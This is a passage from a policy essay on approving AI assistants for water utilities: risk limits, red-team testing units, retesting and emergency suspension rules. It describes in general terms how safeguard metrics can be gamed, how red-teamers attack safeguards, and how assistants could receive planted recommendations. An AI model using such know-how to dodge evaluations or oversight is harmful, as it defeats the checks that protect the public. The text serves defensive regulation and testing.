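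These limits can make a terrible event look acceptable. If the utility's harmful event killed one customer in 100, it would kill 200 people at once, yet each customer's yearly risk of dying from it would be 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable. If all of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States connected such an assistant and each just met the limit, the country could expect five harmful events a year. A national regulator would probably want a much lower rate than a single town would choose, particularly if many systems used the same model and could fail together.

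Meeting a limit is not always enough in British practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major chemical hazards, describes a middle region between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A utility in that region would have to add a cheap second sensor even if it already met the limit. Engineers also disagree about how industry uses such figures. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises that use.

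The procedure fails for a laboratory agent that could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. Estimates of the number of attempts might differ by a factor of 1,000, and the damage could range from a few deaths to millions. Some people would also reject any rate above zero, because those at risk gain little from the experiments. Clymer and colleagues' comparison with the risk without AI avoids part of this dispute, but people would still have to agree on that risk and on how large an increase to allow.

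A regulator can still rank the consequences, name the attackers and require, as aviation does, that no single failure lead to the worst outcome. If the design can't meet that requirement, refusing the connection would be more honest than choosing a rate that lets the design pass.

### Success rate, effort or a judged case

A regulator also has to choose the unit for the threshold, and the main options have different weaknesses. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measures of a safeguard's effectiveness can support deployment thresholds, and presents a quantified safety case as one possible answer.

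| Unit | Easiest way to game it | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Fill the test with weak attacks | Low once someone has built the simulator | High, if the regulator controls the attacks |
| Attacker effort | Use weak testers or restrict their access | High for each expert campaign | High once someone breaks the system faster than the threshold allows |
| Judged safety case | Leave out awkward evidence or find a lenient reviewer | High for both the writer and the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer's skill and authority |

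An attack success rate is the easiest measure to manipulate. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a vendor can cut the rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent by adding 9,000 attacks it knows will fail. Keeping the tests secret makes manipulation harder. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), AISI planned to keep details of its testing methods confidential for this reason, though it did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". But secret tests leak or become outdated, so the regulator would have to keep replacing them.

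Effort is harder to fake if the testers want to win, so Clymer and colleagues recommend paying red-teamers large sums for getting past the safeguards and excluding people with other incentives, such as shares in the developer. Four experts working 160 hours each at $200 an hour would cost $128,000, again an illustrative figure. One advantage of an effort threshold is that anyone can disprove a pass later. If an outsider breaks a system in ten hours, the system no longer meets a 40-hour requirement.

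Only a safety case can cover the operator, the interlock and the shared sensor in one decision. It is also the hardest option to enforce, but a regulator can make enforcement easier by attaching measurable conditions to the case's main claims. For example, the utility's case could state that operators reject at least nine in ten planted recommendations. If they reject only six in ten during a drill, the approval lapses until the utility fixes the problem.

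Approval of an assistant that reads free text should therefore rest on a safety case that includes a minimum level of expert effort, with a success rate as a quick check after each update. A narrow dosing model with a few numerical inputs may need only a success rate or a mathematical proof for the model itself.

### Who tests, and when to test again

No single organisation can do all the testing well. The vendor should run the automated tests on every version. Outside experts should attack each standard configuration, and the regulator should assign them and pay them from a common fee so that vendors can't choose lenient testers. The utility should test its own operators and interlock. Clymer and colleagues add that, apart from its normal patching, the vendor shouldn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, because the system may learn to resist only those testers.

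A retest should concentrate on whatever has changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or filter | Automated tests before the switch, and an expert campaign if the change is large |
| New source of text | Attacks through that source |
| New command or wider limit | The interlock and every permitted sequence |
| Fewer operators or more alarms | How many bad recommendations operators catch |
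| New public attack method | The model, using that method |
| More attacks than assumed | The whole calculation |

Some of these changes happen outside the plant. UK AISI points out that new agent frameworks or new ways around safeguards can affect what users get out of a model after its release. Other changes happen inside the plant and go unrecorded. CISA warned in July that installers had fitted some water systems with cellular modems that may not appear in the owner's records. An assessor should look for unrecorded connections at every retest, since an attacker could use one to bypass the barriers in the calculation.

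### Suspension and emergencies

The operator on shift should be able to disconnect the assistant immediately, without asking a manager who might worry about lost savings. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. After such a warning, the utility should have a deadline to respond, perhaps an hour to disconnect an assistant that can change doses and a week to review one that only summarises records.

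The regulator needs the power to suspend every site that uses the same configuration. The FBI and EPA noted that, in the July attacks, similar network set-ups from outside suppliers may have let attackers repeat their successes across customers. A shared AI assistant could create the same problem. Reconnecting should take longer than disconnecting, and someone other than the vendor should confirm that the cause is gone. Logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, as the agencies advise, would help investigators distinguish the assistant's actions from the staff's.

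In an emergency, a utility may want to use an unapproved model or give an approved one more freedom. A total ban could lead to deaths if the model would have helped restore clean water. But attackers can cause an emergency to get the rules relaxed, and the model may then have bad information. The July attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, and some operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing. A model connected during such an attack might have no current readings, or false ones.

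A reasonable rule would let a named manager authorise an unapproved model to read data and give advice for up to 72 hours. The model could not send commands, and nobody could widen the interlock's limits for it. The utility would inform the regulator within 24 hours and keep full records. A second authorisation in the same year would need the regulator's consent. Without that condition, a utility with frequent staff shortages could avoid the gate by repeatedly declaring emergencies.

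Suspending an approved assistant can cause an emergency if the plant no longer has the staff to run without it. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test their fallback systems routinely. Before approving an assistant, the regulator should require the utility to complete a successful drill without it, lasting at least as long as the utility expects a repair or replacement to take.
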